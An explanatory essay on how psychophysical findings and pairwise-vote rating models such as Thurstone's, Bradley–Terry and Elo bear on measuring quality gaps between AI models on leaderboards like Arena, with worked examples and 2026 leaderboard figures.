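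Most people who evaluate AI give ratings in a few categories, such as stars, rather than open-ended numbers, known as magnitude estimates. Stevens and Galanter (1957), in *Ratio scales and category scales for a dozen perceptual continua*, compared the two methods on the same stimuli. For loudness, brightness, heaviness, duration and other questions of "how much", category ratings rose by less and less for equal increases in the magnitude estimates. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) note that this relationship is often close to logarithmic. For example, sounds that listeners estimate at 10, 20 and 40 might receive ratings of 2, 3 and 4. For questions of "where" or "what kind", such as the position of a point or the pitch of a tone, the two methods roughly agreed.

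Stevens attributed the curve to how well listeners can tell sounds apart. They easily hear small differences between quiet sounds, so they make the categories at that end of the scale narrow. A given difference is harder to hear between loud sounds, so each category there covers a wider range. On this account, category ratings compress perceived loudness, while magnitude estimates measure it accurately.

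Others thought the magnitude estimates were distorted. Fred Attneave proposed in 1962 that numbers feel compressed, much as brightness does, so people exaggerate when they use them to describe a sensation. In a later version of this theory, someone who calls a stimulus seven times as intense as another perceives a ratio of only about 3.8. Category ratings would then be more accurate than magnitude estimates. Warren Torgerson suggested in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, whether an experimenter asks for a ratio or a difference. If so, the data alone could not show whether that relation is a ratio or a difference.

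Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, tested this with data from nine experiments. Ratios and differences can put pairs in different orders. For example, 4 and 1 have a larger ratio than 7 and 3 but a smaller difference. People who compute both should therefore order some pairs differently when asked for ratios than when asked for differences. Instead, their "ratios" rose almost exactly in step with their "differences", both for weights and tones and for things without a physical unit, such as how likable an adjective makes a person sound. Birnbaum concluded that people subtract in both cases and then convert the result into whatever kind of number the experimenter asks for.

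That conversion depends on the instructions. In one pair of experiments with the same grey papers, the largest average answer was 5.3 times in the group whose examples on the form went up to "four times" and 7.4 times in the group whose examples went up to "eight times". Birnbaum was defending a theory he had helped to develop, and a tiny effect of asking for ratios could have escaped notice. Even so, it is hard to believe that either method measures sensation directly when changing the examples can move the answers this much. The curve that Stevens and Galanter found shows that ratings are compressed relative to magnitude estimates, but it can't show which of the two distorts what people feel.

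### How a rating depends on the other items

Allen Parducci's range-frequency model (1965) describes how people hand out the categories on a form. They try to spread the categories evenly over the range from the lowest item to the highest, but they also try to use each category about equally often. The rating is a compromise:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

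F = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

*J* is the item's position on the rating scale, from 0 for the bottom category to 1 for the top, and *w* is the weight the person gives to the range. Ranks count up from the lowest item. Suppose a taster rates the sweetness of five lemonades on a scale of 1 to 5, one lemonade has a perceived sweetness of 60, and *w* is one half. That lemonade's rating is then 1 + 4 × *J*.

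| Perceived sweetness of the five lemonades | R for the 60 | F for the 60 | Rating of the 60 | Rating of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 20, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 5 |

The same lemonade's rating falls from 3.5 to 1.9 as the others get sweeter, and the gap between it and the sweetest one grows from 1.5 points to 3.1. The strongest AI models are often close together in capability. If people rate only those models, Parducci's model predicts that the ratings will stretch the gaps between them rather than compress them.

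Harry Helson's theory of the *adaptation level*, from the 1940s, is simpler. People judge everything against a neutral point, which is a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of the items they are judging, the background, and their past experience. For weights of 100, 200 and 400 grams, ignoring background and past experience, the neutral point is 200 grams, so the middle weight feels neither heavy nor light. Adding weights of 800 and 1,600 grams raises the neutral point to 400 grams, so the 200-gram weight now feels light. Helson's theory uses only this average, while Parducci's also takes into account the range of the items and how crowded together they are.

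Because the average includes past experience, Helson's theory also predicts reference drift, which Chen and colleagues looked for among Arena's voters.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found that context affects both how people name colours and how similar they judge them to be. As in earlier work, the number of blue items in a set changed what people were willing to call blue. In a separate task, people judged the similarity between colours without naming them, and these judgments changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. Relative judgments may therefore depend on context too, though this experiment doesn't show that people would change their minds about which of two items is better.

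### Comparison with recent items

An experimenter plays ten tones of different loudness, numbers them from 1 to 10, and then replays them in random order for a listener to identify by number. Listeners do this badly, even though they can tell any two neighbouring tones apart when those are the only two in the test. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) report in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* that, for almost every sense, people can identify only a very small number of items perfectly, and that this number hardly grows as the experimenter adds more items.

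Spacing the items further apart barely reduces errors either. In one experiment, the tones ran from 420 to 563 hertz for some listeners and from 363 to 652 hertz for others, and both groups made nearly the same errors. This rules out the explanation that the tones were too similar to tell apart. People evidently struggle to hold a fixed scale in mind.

The errors also depend on the preceding tones. A tone in the middle of the range sounds closer to the last tone than it really is, and slightly further from the tones before that. Listeners also did better in an experiment where each tone was close in loudness to the one before it. Stewart and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people judge how far each tone is from the previous one, instead of comparing it with stored absolute loudnesses. They then add that distance to the previous tone's number, which the experimenter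 has just told them.

Competing models assume that people have a long-term memory for loudness, and some of them explain well why people can name only a few loudness levels. They explain the influence of recent tones less well. None of these experiments closely resembles a year of using chatbots, where nobody tells users the correct rating after every answer and the last answer may have come from the same chatbot. The cautious conclusion is that a user's rating of 4 out of 5 for a chatbot probably depends heavily on which ones the user has tried lately.

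### Listening tests of synthetic speech

Speech researchers have tested such effects on ratings of synthesized speech, which is closer to AI output than lifted weights are. Listeners usually hear one recording at a time and rate it from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a *mean opinion score*. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) started from an existing test of 187 sources, mostly systems from over a decade of speech technology, and ran new tests on the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. The recordings came from the same collection, and no listener rated more than one of these groups.

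Listeners who heard only the top 11 systems used the whole scale. No recording from those 11 received a 1 in the original test, but many did in the new one. The system that came last among the 11 lost 1.28 points. Its original score could have been too high by chance, which would explain some of the drop, because Cooper and Yamagishi picked the systems by their original ratings and suspected that this one had ranked too high. But at every level, the system that dropped most lost between 0.89 and 1.28 points.

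The narrower tests also revealed differences that the wide test had hidden. In the original test, which included many bad systems, only 2 of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 differed significantly, even with hundreds of ratings averaged per system. In the tests of 11 and 23 systems, 25 of those pairs did. Yet the listeners didn't stretch the scale completely. They still gave high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of how good the speech was in absolute terms.

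Adding better systems to a test has the opposite effect. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which three systems from 2013 competed with four modern ones. The old systems kept their order but scored a full point lower, and the difference between two of them was no longer significant. Tacotron 2, a well-known system, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Stronger competition would produce such a decline, but those tests also used different listeners and sentences, so the evidence is only suggestive.

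In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) studied ratings near the top of the scale. They tested codecs, programs that shrink speech recordings for transmission, on 100 recordings and compared three ways of rating them. The first was the ordinary five-point scale. In the second, listeners heard several versions side by side, along with the clean original and a deliberately poor version, and scored them from 0 to 100. In the third, they heard one codec at a time, still with the clean original and the poor version for comparison.

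When the codecs differed a lot, all three methods ranked them in the same order. With four high-quality codecs and a fairly good "poor" version, the five-point ratings could not separate any codec from the next. Ratings made against a clean original could, although the difference between the best two was small. Listeners could therefore hear much of what the five-point ratings missed. Those ratings were close together largely because the scale was coarse and listeners had no reference, but someone who saw only the five-point scores might have concluded that listeners could not hear the differences.

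Comparing recordings with fixed examples can also distort scores. Lechler and Balić found that two codecs swapped rank depending on how poor the low-quality example was, and could not explain why. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study with 42 listeners, found that one group scored some muffled recordings much lower when they served as the low-quality example, or low "anchor", than when they appeared among similar recordings. That group's training had explicitly mentioned the anchors. In an earlier test with the same kind of scale, *ODAQ* (2024) found that listeners avoided both ends of it, which pushes the scores of the best and worst systems towards the middle.

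### Do these laws apply to AI?

AI capability has no physical unit, unlike the weights Weber studied, and people have to infer it from a model's work, whereas Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners heard everything they had to judge. When a task ceiling makes two models' answers equally good, no law of perception can explain why the models look alike. Readers who lack the knowledge to spot an error miss it entirely, rather than perceiving it faintly as they would a dim light.

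It isn't clear what Weber's law would mean for most measures of AI. Suppose the smallest difference judges could notice between models on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 3 points at a score of 130 and 3.5 points at 150. Both differences are about 2.3% of the score, which fits Weber's law. But the index's zero is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same differences would be 10% and 7% of the score, and Weber's law would no longer hold.

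METR's time horizon has a true zero. If people noticed an improvement only when the horizon grew by half, from 2 hours to 3 or from 20 hours to 30, their judgments would follow Weber's law perfectly. But each of these increases corresponds to about the same gain in Ho and colleagues' capability score, so by that score the judges' sensitivity would not decline even as AI improved.

The constants measured for the senses don't carry over to other judgements either. *Frequency of occurrence as a psychophysical continuum* (1976) measured how well people judge how common English words are, which they know from experience rather than by sight or hearing. The Weber fraction was 3.3, so people noticed a difference only when one word was about four times as common as another, whereas a 5% difference was enough in the example of the weights. Sometimes people even discriminate better towards the top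 of a scale. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* reanalysed data showing that people looking at scatterplots detect smaller differences in correlation when the correlation is already high. AI improvements might also be easier to notice near the top in some areas, since a single mistake is easier to see in a nearly perfect translation than in a bad one.

The findings about context apply more easily to AI than the laws of Weber, Fechner and Stevens, because they don't require a physical unit and already cover speech quality. They suggest that star ratings of an old model will fall after a much better one arrives, that a test restricted to leading models will separate them better than one that includes weak models, and that a reference answer will help judges see differences, as the professional's work may have done in the Remote Labor Index. These are hypotheses about AI, and speech tests can't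 confirm them. Listeners can hear bad audio without training, but judging a legal brief takes knowledge that a better rating form won't supply.

### The missing measurement

Even without a law to go with it, a just noticeable difference for AI answers would let researchers say how much a model must improve on a named measure before 75% of choices favour it. Louis Thurstone's model, an ancestor of Arena's ratings, turns such choice rates into distances. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured this threshold for people judging the quality of a language model's answers, though several recent papers come close.

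Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, compared a model with a version of itself that stores its numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes it cheaper to run. The quality of their answers was indistinguishable in English and Chinese, to within 0.3 points. That figure is the precision of Kaplan's procedure and doesn't show what a human reader would notice. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), AI judges trained for the task recognized text from 4-bit models more than 85% of the time when they had other texts to compare it with, but could hardly do so from a single text. Both results may be right, because a judge can notice a difference in style even when it doesn't make the answer worse. The second result also resembles the gap between relative and absolute judgment in people, though the judges were machines.

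In an experiment reported in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), 15 people compared answers from a large model with answers that a tiny model began and the large one finished. They judged 49.3% of the pairs equivalent. The experiment compared only one pair of systems, so it can't show how large a difference must be before people notice it. People may also have called two answers equivalent when they saw a difference but didn't care about it.

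*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) measured discrimination more formally, but participants judged whether answers came from a person or from GPT-5, not which were better. It reports a statistic called d′, which is zero for pure guessing and doesn't depend on a judge's general tendency to say "AI". People scored 0.77 in one task and 0.27 in another. For an unbiased judge who sees one answer at a time, those scores correspond to being right about 65% and 55% of the time. GPT-5 scored about 2 in both tasks, or roughly 85% correct, so the answers contained clues that most people missed. Limited discrimination was the problem, at least in this case, but the result doesn't show how large the differences felt to those who noticed them.

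Image researchers measure how large a change must be before it is noticed. *Mathematical framework for perception-driven parameter choice in image denoising* (2026) aims to find the smallest visible difference in how noisy a picture looks, and *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares how much distortion AI models and people need before they notice it. Such thresholds are harder to measure for essays, because there is no way to lower an essay's quality by an exact amount that is as simple as adding noise to a picture.

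Machine translation offers the closest substitute. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) used human ratings of 6,530 pairs of translation systems to estimate how far apart two systems must score on an automatic measure before people notice a difference. At a gap of 1.79 points on BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, the higher-scoring system also had the higher human rating in 75% of pairs.

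This threshold describes average ratings of whole systems rather than one reader's choices, so it isn't a true just noticeable difference. BLEU is also a poor guide to quality, so some of the disagreements must come from errors in BLEU. The threshold also depended on what people were comparing. A 2-point gap brought about 90% agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55%, barely above chance, when the systems were unrelated. People may likewise find it easier to judge a new version of a familiar chatbot than a rival company's chatbot.

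Kocmi and colleagues also wondered whether a gain from 20 to 21 points is as noticeable as a gain from 60 to 61, which is Weber's question applied to language quality. They did not have enough data to answer it.

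## How pairwise votes become Elo scores and where differences get lost

A single vote doesn't record how much better one answer seemed, but many votes together give an idea of the size of the difference, because people disagree more often when two answers are close in quality. If 51 of 100 voters prefer model A to model B, voters probably see the two as almost equal. If 95 prefer A, the models are far apart. Arena converts these percentages into gaps between the models' ratings.

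### Thurstone's noisy comparisons

The method goes back to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which deals with things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting or of children's drawings. Thurstone started from the fact that judges are inconsistent. A teacher who compares the same two pages of handwriting several times may prefer the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. Thurstone therefore treated the perceived quality of a page as a quantity that varies around an average, *S*. The variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the teacher prefers whichever page seems better at that moment. If the two perceptions vary independently, then:

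S_1 − S_2 = x × √(σ_1² + σ_2²)

Here *x* is the first page's share of the votes, converted to standard deviations. A share of 50% gives an *x* of 0, 84% gives 1 and 98% gives 2.

In the simplest version of the law, σ is the same for every page and serves as the unit of distance. Two pages are then one unit apart if the better one wins 76% of comparisons, and two units apart if it wins 92%.

Thurstone first stated the law for one person who judges each pair many times. He thought it would usually also hold for a group in which each person judges each pair once, unless prejudices for or against some feature of the items split the group. Arena's voters might be split this way if, for example, programmers like short answers and students like long ones.

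### From odds to Elo points

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess in 1928. The model gives each competitor a positive strength, π:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The odds that one competitor beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 at odds of 3 to 1, or three times out of four. This means that odds multiply across matchups. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

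Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, as they do in Fechner's law. The Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, uses 400 points for each factor of ten in the odds:

R = 400 × log10(π) + constant

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1 / 1.56, or about 64%. A constant added to every rating cancels out, so only the gaps between ratings matter.

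| Gap in Elo points | Odds for the stronger model | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 to 1 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Win rates flatten out as the Elo gap between two models grows. The first 100 Elo points add 14 percentage points to the stronger model's win rate, while going from 400 to 500 adds less than 4. Converting win rates to Elo scores undoes this flattening, and the Elo scale has no upper limit. A model that wins 99 votes in 100 is 798 points ahead, and one that wins 999 in 1,000 is 1,200 points ahead.

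If a model wins every vote, its rating is infinite. According to Hamilton and colleagues, all ratings are finite if and only if, however the competitors are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Large gaps are also hard to measure. With 1,000 votes on a pair, the margin of error is about 22 Elo points at a win rate of 55% but about 108 at 99%.

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model usually fit data about equally well, but they give different sizes for very large gaps. A 99.9% win rate implies a gap 6 times as large as a 76% win rate does under the Bradley–Terry model, but only 4.4 times as large under Thurstone's. Lewis's objection that the step sizes in ECI depend on an assumed curve therefore applies to Elo ratings too, although it hardly matters for AI models with similar ratings.

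Real votes never fit one set of strengths perfectly, so Arena uses the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. It used to update ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

Updating the ratings after each vote made them depend on the order of the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, an announcement by the research group that started the site, explains why the group switched to fitting all the votes at once. Chess players improve and decline, so their recent games should count for more, but a frozen model doesn't change, so its old votes should count as much as its new ones.

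### What an Elo point measures

An Elo gap depends on the average difference in perceived quality relative to how much perceptions vary. Suppose a second group of voters perceives the same average differences as the first but is twice as inconsistent. A 200-point gap becomes 100 points as the stronger model's win rate falls from 76% to 64%, and a 400-point gap becomes 200 as the win rate falls from 91% to 76%. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, among strong models as well as weak ones, so this is not compression.

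Elo scores therefore measure the gap between two models relative to how inconsistent the votes are. On Arena, some of that inconsistency comes from the prompts, since voters write their own and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

A just noticeable difference, by the usual 75% convention, is always 191 Elo points. The Elo scale therefore treats all such differences as equally large, as does the usual derivation of Fechner's law. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) showed that they can vary in size. Suppose three pages of handwriting have average perceived qualities of 0, 1 and 2.5, and judges disagree more about the better pages, with standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. The second page beats the first in 71% of comparisons, and the third beats the second equally often. Both gaps are therefore 156 Elo points, although the second gap in perceived quality is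 1.5 times as large as the first.

Arena's ratings would have this flaw if voters disagreed more about the answers of stronger models, perhaps because those answers are longer and more technical. The ratings would then look compressed even if voters, on average, perceived every step at its full size. Thurstone thought equal variation was probably a safe assumption for lifted weights but doubted it for English compositions, which are more like a chatbot's answers. He thought researchers should check the assumption in each case.

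Careless voting, by contrast, shrinks large gaps by a larger proportion than small ones. Suppose a fifth of votes are random clicks. If careful voters prefer one model 64% of the time, it wins 61% of all votes, and its lead shrinks from 100 Elo points to 79. If careful voters prefer it 99% of the time, it wins 89% of all votes, and its lead shrinks from 800 points to 367. A 100-point gap shrinks to 79 whether the two models are strong or weak.

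### How easy prompts shrink gaps

Although the Elo scale has no upper limit, easy prompts can limit how far apart two models get. Suppose a model wins a vote for certain only when it alone solves the prompt, and all other votes are coin flips. If the models solve shares p_A and p_B of the prompts, then:

A's win rate = 1/2 + (p_A − p_B) / 2

On everyday prompts, model A might solve 100% and model B 90%. A wins the 10% of votes on prompts that only it solves and half of the other 90%, which makes 55%, or a lead of 35 Elo points. On hard prompts, with the same judges, the same two models might solve 80% and 20%. A then wins 80% of the votes and leads by 241 points.

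On the everyday prompts, A already solves everything, so no future model could lead B by more than 35 points. Prompts that are too hard also hide differences. If A solves 5% of them and B solves none, A leads by only 17 points.

Easy prompts can also produce the same pattern as compression. Suppose four models, equally spaced on ECI as in the earlier example, solve 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of the voters' prompts. The Elo gaps between neighbouring models are then 81, 53 and 24 points. A graph of Elo against ECI would flatten as if each step impressed people less than the last, even though every voter in the example spots every failure that separates the models.

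When both answers are correct, real voters may prefer the clearer or friendlier one instead of choosing at random. Elo gaps can therefore keep growing on prompts that every model solves, but those gaps reflect presentation more than problem-solving.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar case with real votes on a rival leaderboard. It compares Claude models with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers. The versions with extended thinking won more often on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to affect the overall ranking. Only 12.4% of the prompts involved coding and 4.0% involved reasoning.

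Overall, Claude Opus 4.1 was rated 26 points lower with extended thinking than without it. But part of the gap comes from Scale AI's adjustments, which lower the ratings of models that are slow to load. Before any adjustments, the two versions tied for second place.

### Ties and "both are bad"

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties, so LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The Arena code reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) counts "both are bad" votes the same way. In the examples above, it makes no difference whether voters who see two equally good answers press "tie" or pick one at random, because random picks also average half a win and half a loss.

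In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", which leaves 64.3% with a winner. If a model wins two thirds of these decisive votes, it leads by 120 Elo points when only they are counted. If every tie and "both are bad" vote also counts as half a win for each side, the model's share falls to 61% and its lead to 76 points. The same change would reduce a 400-point lead to 203.

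This treatment also discards how good voters thought the answers were, so a tie between two excellent answers affects the ratings the same way as a tie between two useless ones. If voters became pickier, the ratings could move closer together even though nobody's preferences had changed. For example, if voters still preferred one model 2 to 1 but the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 10% to 30%, that model's lead would shrink from 108 points to 83.

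Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of Arena votes, instead codes "both are bad" as a loss. In *I tried to plot AGI on the same Elo scale*, Hugging Face user endolith suggested adding an imaginary ideal model that ties with both models when a voter presses "tie" and beats both when the voter rejects both answers. The distance to the ideal model would then show how often voters are satisfied. But if voters' standards rose, the ideal model would rise too, and real models would seem to get worse.

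In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a tie means that two models are equally good. They used three sets of Arena votes, about 160,000 in total, of which 30–40% were ties of either kind. They went through the votes in order, predicting each one from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for ties improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though they were still predicting ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help.

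Ties were about 37% more likely on very easy prompts, while the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. The gains in prediction were small, and an AI model, not people, rated how easy the prompts were. Still, this suggests that a tie often reflects an easy prompt rather than two equal models, as we would expect if the task had a ceiling.

Leaving ties out doesn't recover the true gap, however. Suppose voters on the everyday prompts press "tie" whenever both models succeed. The size of the measured gap then depends almost entirely on the rule for counting ties. If ties count as half a win, A leads B by 35 points. If they don't count, A has won every remaining vote, so its lead is infinite.

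### When one number is not enough

Bradley–Terry assumes that each AI model has one strength that is the same against every opponent and on every prompt. This assumption fails if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If each pair has the same number of votes, all three get the same rating, which predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes Arena's methods, explains that even when the assumption is false, the ratings are still the set whose predictions come closest to the votes. Arena showed closely matched pairs more often, so Chiang and colleagues weighted the votes to make every pair of models count equally. The result is a well-defined average, but it may not be what a user who cares about one kind of work needs.

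The mix of prompts affects this average. If 90% of prompts are like the everyday ones above and 10% are hard, A wins 57.5% of votes and leads by 53 points. If half are hard, A leads by 127 points. Gaps between the same models can therefore grow when people bring harder problems to Arena.

Separate leaderboards for different tasks avoid some of this mixing, but Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) point out in *Polyrating* that existing rating systems don't allow meaningful comparisons across tasks. Each leaderboard has its own arbitrary zero, so a model with 1,500 points for coding and 1,400 for writing isn't necessarily better at coding. Gaps between models' scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because voters may be more consistent about code than about poems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a method that goes further by ranking models separately for each prompt.

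A single model name can also cover versions that differ in strength. LMSYS had combined the votes for two versions of GPT-4 under one name. When it separated them, the older version was 49 points ahead. LMSYS could not tell at first whether voters really preferred the older version or whether the voters and prompts had changed, so it brought the retired version back to collect new votes.

Presentation matters too. Scale AI found that answers 2,000 tokens (short fragments of text) longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. A more capable model that writes briefly could therefore get a lower rating than a weaker one that writes at length. LMArena and Scale AI both adjust for style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

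log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ × (difference in style)

Here β is the logarithm of a model's strength, and γ measures how much voters favour a feature such as length. The adjustment works well if style doesn't affect the quality of an answer. But if a longer answer is better because it covers something the shorter one left out, adjusting for length removes part of a real difference.

### Do models in between restore lost distance?

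If one model beats another almost every time, it is hard to tell from their direct votes how far apart they are. Comparing both with models in between should help, since the odds of winning multiply along the chain. The early Arena votes that Chiang and colleagues published fit this rule well. GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of votes, and the older GPT-4 beat the small model Mistral 7B in 80%. Multiplying those odds predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Mistral 7B in 89% of votes, and it won 90%. A longer chain, through the older GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, predicts 87%. Only 144 votes compared GPT-4 Turbo with Mistral 7B directly, so the small discrepancies could be due to chance.

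A chain of intermediate models can recover some of the gap that random votes remove. In the example with one random vote in five, a direct comparison shrinks an 800-point gap to 367 points. If seven models stand between the two at intervals of 100 points, each of the eight steps measures about 79 points, and the total is 634.

Adding models of intermediate strength can't recover the Elo difference lost to easy prompts, because those prompts shrink the gap between every pair of models. Suppose a tenth of prompts are hard, two models solve 80% and 20% of them, and votes on the other prompts are coin flips. The stronger model leads by 21 Elo points. Adding a third model that solves 50% of the hard prompts splits this gap into two of about 10 points each, which still add up to 21. If all the models solve every prompt, every gap is zero, however many models are added.

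Chains of comparisons can even exaggerate a gap in the votes. Suppose each new model wins every vote against all its predecessors on the hardest tenth of prompts, while votes on the other prompts are coin flips. Every newer model then beats every older one 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 Elo points, however many generations separate them. If Arena compared only successive generations, the ratings would put the first and eleventh models 349 points apart. That gap implies that the eleventh would win 88% of votes against the first, when it would actually win 55%.

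With three generations and equal numbers of votes on all three pairs, the fitted ratings are a compromise that puts neighbours 23 points apart and the first and third 47 points apart. A rating gap therefore depends on which models were compared with each other, as well as on how good they are.

### The parallel with chess engines

The best chess programs, called engines, are hard to tell apart, like two chatbots answering easy questions. They rarely make a losing mistake from the normal starting position, so most of their games end in draws. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against the engine Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Counting each draw as half a point gives AlphaZero a score of 64%, a lead of 100 Elo points, while leaving out the draws gives it a score of 100% and an infinite lead.

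As engines get stronger, they draw more often and the Elo gaps between them shrink. If the better engine wins 4 games in 100 and draws the rest, it leads by only 14 Elo points. Engine tournaments therefore often start games from positions that favor one side. Each pair of engines plays the position twice and swaps sides, so neither benefits overall. A stronger engine may win with the better side and then draw with the worse one. If it does this in 20 of 100 pairs of games and the other 80 are split evenly, it scores 55% and leads by 35 Elo points.

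Unbalanced positions, like the hard prompts in the earlier example, let a difference in skill affect the result. Neither the 35 points nor the 14 is the true gap, since each figure depends on the starting positions. In chess the rules determine who has won, but a voter who gives two chatbots a hard problem must be able to recognise the better answer.

Making the starting position more unbalanced helps only up to a point. If the advantage is so large that either engine wins with the better side, each engine wins one game of every pair, and their scores are equal again.

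## What arena votes show about gaps between models

Hard prompts can reveal differences between two AI models, much as unbalanced positions do between two chess engines, but most Arena prompts are easier. Arena classifies about a third of its prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert level (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). It still has a large record of how people judge AI models against each other, and reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

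### The top of the board in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, the top 15 models on Arena's text board had ratings between 1,493 and 1,527. At that gap, the first model would win 55% of votes against the fifteenth, with ties counted as half a win. A few days earlier, even the hundredth model was only 87 points behind the leader, which would win 62% of votes against it. Only the small models of 2023 would lose almost every time. The lowest-rated of these is 573 points behind the leader and would lose 96% of votes against it.

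The range of scores among the top nine models on Arena has also narrowed, from 43 points in early December 2025 to 25 points in November 2026. This is partly because companies now release new versions so often that closely related models fill the top of the leaderboard. Five of the nine are Claude models and three are versions of Gemini 4.

Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board in February 2026, scores 1,503, while Claude Fable 5.2, released nine months later, scores 1,502. Yet Fable 5.2 completed about ten times as many projects as Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index, though it was tested separately and may have had better software tools.

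No model that joined between February and late September beat Opus 4.6 by more than a point. Then Claude Opus 5.5 (1,507), Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) and Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) all arrived within two months. Voters preferred these new models, so they had evidently not reached a limit beyond which every model looked the same to them.

Small gaps make exact ranks unreliable, so Arena now prints a range of possible ranks beside each rating. Opus 5.5's range is third to tenth. In 2026, researchers found that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first. A rough calculation makes this plausible. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led by 4 points and had taken part in only 4,273 votes. If it wins a little under 60% of its votes, deleting about 60 of its wins would erase the lead. Deleting 60 votes at random would have almost no effect, since some of them would be losses. The finding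 therefore shows that first place can depend on very few people, not that the ratings are badly wrong.

Counting ties narrows the gaps further. When Arena leaves them out, the top ten models span 36 points instead of 29. Even then, the leader would win only 55% of votes against the tenth-ranked model.

### General and expert prompts

In December 2025, LMArena compared ratings on general prompts with ratings on expert prompts for 139 models, all above 1,300 points. In that comparison, xAI's Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts but trailed it by 105 on expert ones.

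This reversal was probably noise. The 5-point gap was well within the margin of error, which was 7 or 8 points for each model. By November 2026, with about 70,000 votes for each model, Arena had Opus 11 points ahead on general prompts too. A real reversal would seem to rule out pure compression, which shrinks gaps but can't change their direction.

The size of the change is better evidence, because it is too large for general ratings to be just a shrunken copy of expert ratings. If they were, widening the gap from 11 points to 105 would mean stretching every gap nearly tenfold. The 139 models covered about 190 points on general prompts, so they would cover some 1,800 on expert prompts. The actual changes were far too small for that. Opus 4.5 had the largest gain, at 85 points, while models that reason before answering had a median gain of 15 and the rest had a median loss of 9. Opus 4.5 must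 be especially good at something that expert prompts require, or Grok 4.1 at something that general users like.

The 105-point gap is also imprecise. If expert prompts made up 5.5% of these models' votes, Opus's expert rating was based on about 500 votes and Grok's on about 800. The margin of error for each rating is therefore 30 points or more, and the true gap could easily be 60 points or 150. Opus also stood out because it gained more than any of the other 138 models, and the largest gain in a group that size is usually partly due to luck.

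Across the whole list, expert prompts seem to widen the gap between stronger and weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5 versions and later reasoning models gained 14 to 35 points, while its GPT-4 family lost 13 to 39. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained 14 to 40, while its smaller Gemma models lost 33 to 70. Models that were already ahead mostly gained, so their leads grew. Clear exceptions include Grok 4.1, which lost 25 points although it was among the leaders, and the older, smaller Grok 3 Mini, which gained 37. Expert prompts may reward reasoning in particular rather than general capability.

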